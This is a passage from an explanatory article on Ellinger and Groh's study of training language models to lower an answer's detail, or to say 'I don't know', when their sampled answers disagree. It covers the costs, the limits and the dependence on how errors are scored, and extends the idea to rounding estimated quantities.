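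For Ministral, DRAG did better on places than training did, and for Qwen the two did about equally well. However, DRAG has to sample 20 answers and then combine them for every question. Training requires that much sampling only when developers prepare the training data.

The gains also depend on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, so the training is useful mainly when a wrong answer is worse than none. When Ellinger and Groh scored wrong answers as 0 instead of −1, all four trained models scored lower than the originals on places, and Qwen also scored lower on dates. In these cases, the models lost more by leaving out correct details than they gained by giving correct answers more often.

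Training on agreement also doesn't correct a mistake that a model makes consistently. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but Gemma gave 1898 in all 20 samples, and the trained version gave the same year. Gemma's samples agreed so often that only about 2% of its training answers on people were "I don't know", compared with 22% for LFM. This may be why the trained version answered too often. On further questions about subjects such as authors and spouses, it often gave a wrong answer where the original had said "I don't know".

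### From dates to quantities

Ellinger and Groh also tested whether the trained models left out detail when they were unsure. They used three further sets of questions and measured confidence by the token probabilities of the original model's answers. In all 12 combinations of model and question set, the odds that the trained model gave a coarser answer were higher where the original had been least confident than where it had been most confident, by a factor of about 1.3 to 11. The pattern was less certain for questions about common misconceptions after Ellinger and Groh adjusted for the length and detail of the original answers.

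A model can therefore learn to show its confidence through how detailed its answer is, but readers can't assume that an ordinary model does this. The main tests covered only dates and places, which already have coarser levels such as years and countries. For an estimated quantity, the closest equivalent is a larger rounding unit. For example, a model could learn to give a population to the smallest unit at which 16 of its 20 answers agree after rounding.

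This would work for the well-informed model in the invented town example if its answers followed its predictive distribution. About 80% of its answers would round to 40,000 at the nearest 5,000, and about 99% would at the nearest 10,000. The model would usually learn to answer 40,000 to the nearest 5,000 or 10,000, and it would have to state which because the zeros don't show it.

Rounded to the nearest 10,000, only about 13% of the poorly informed model's answers would be 40,000. Rounded to the nearest 100,000, about 61% would be zero and most of the rest would be 100,000. Neither value would account for 80% of the answers, so the model would learn to say "I don't know", even though it could have given a useful 80% range of 14,500 to 110,000.
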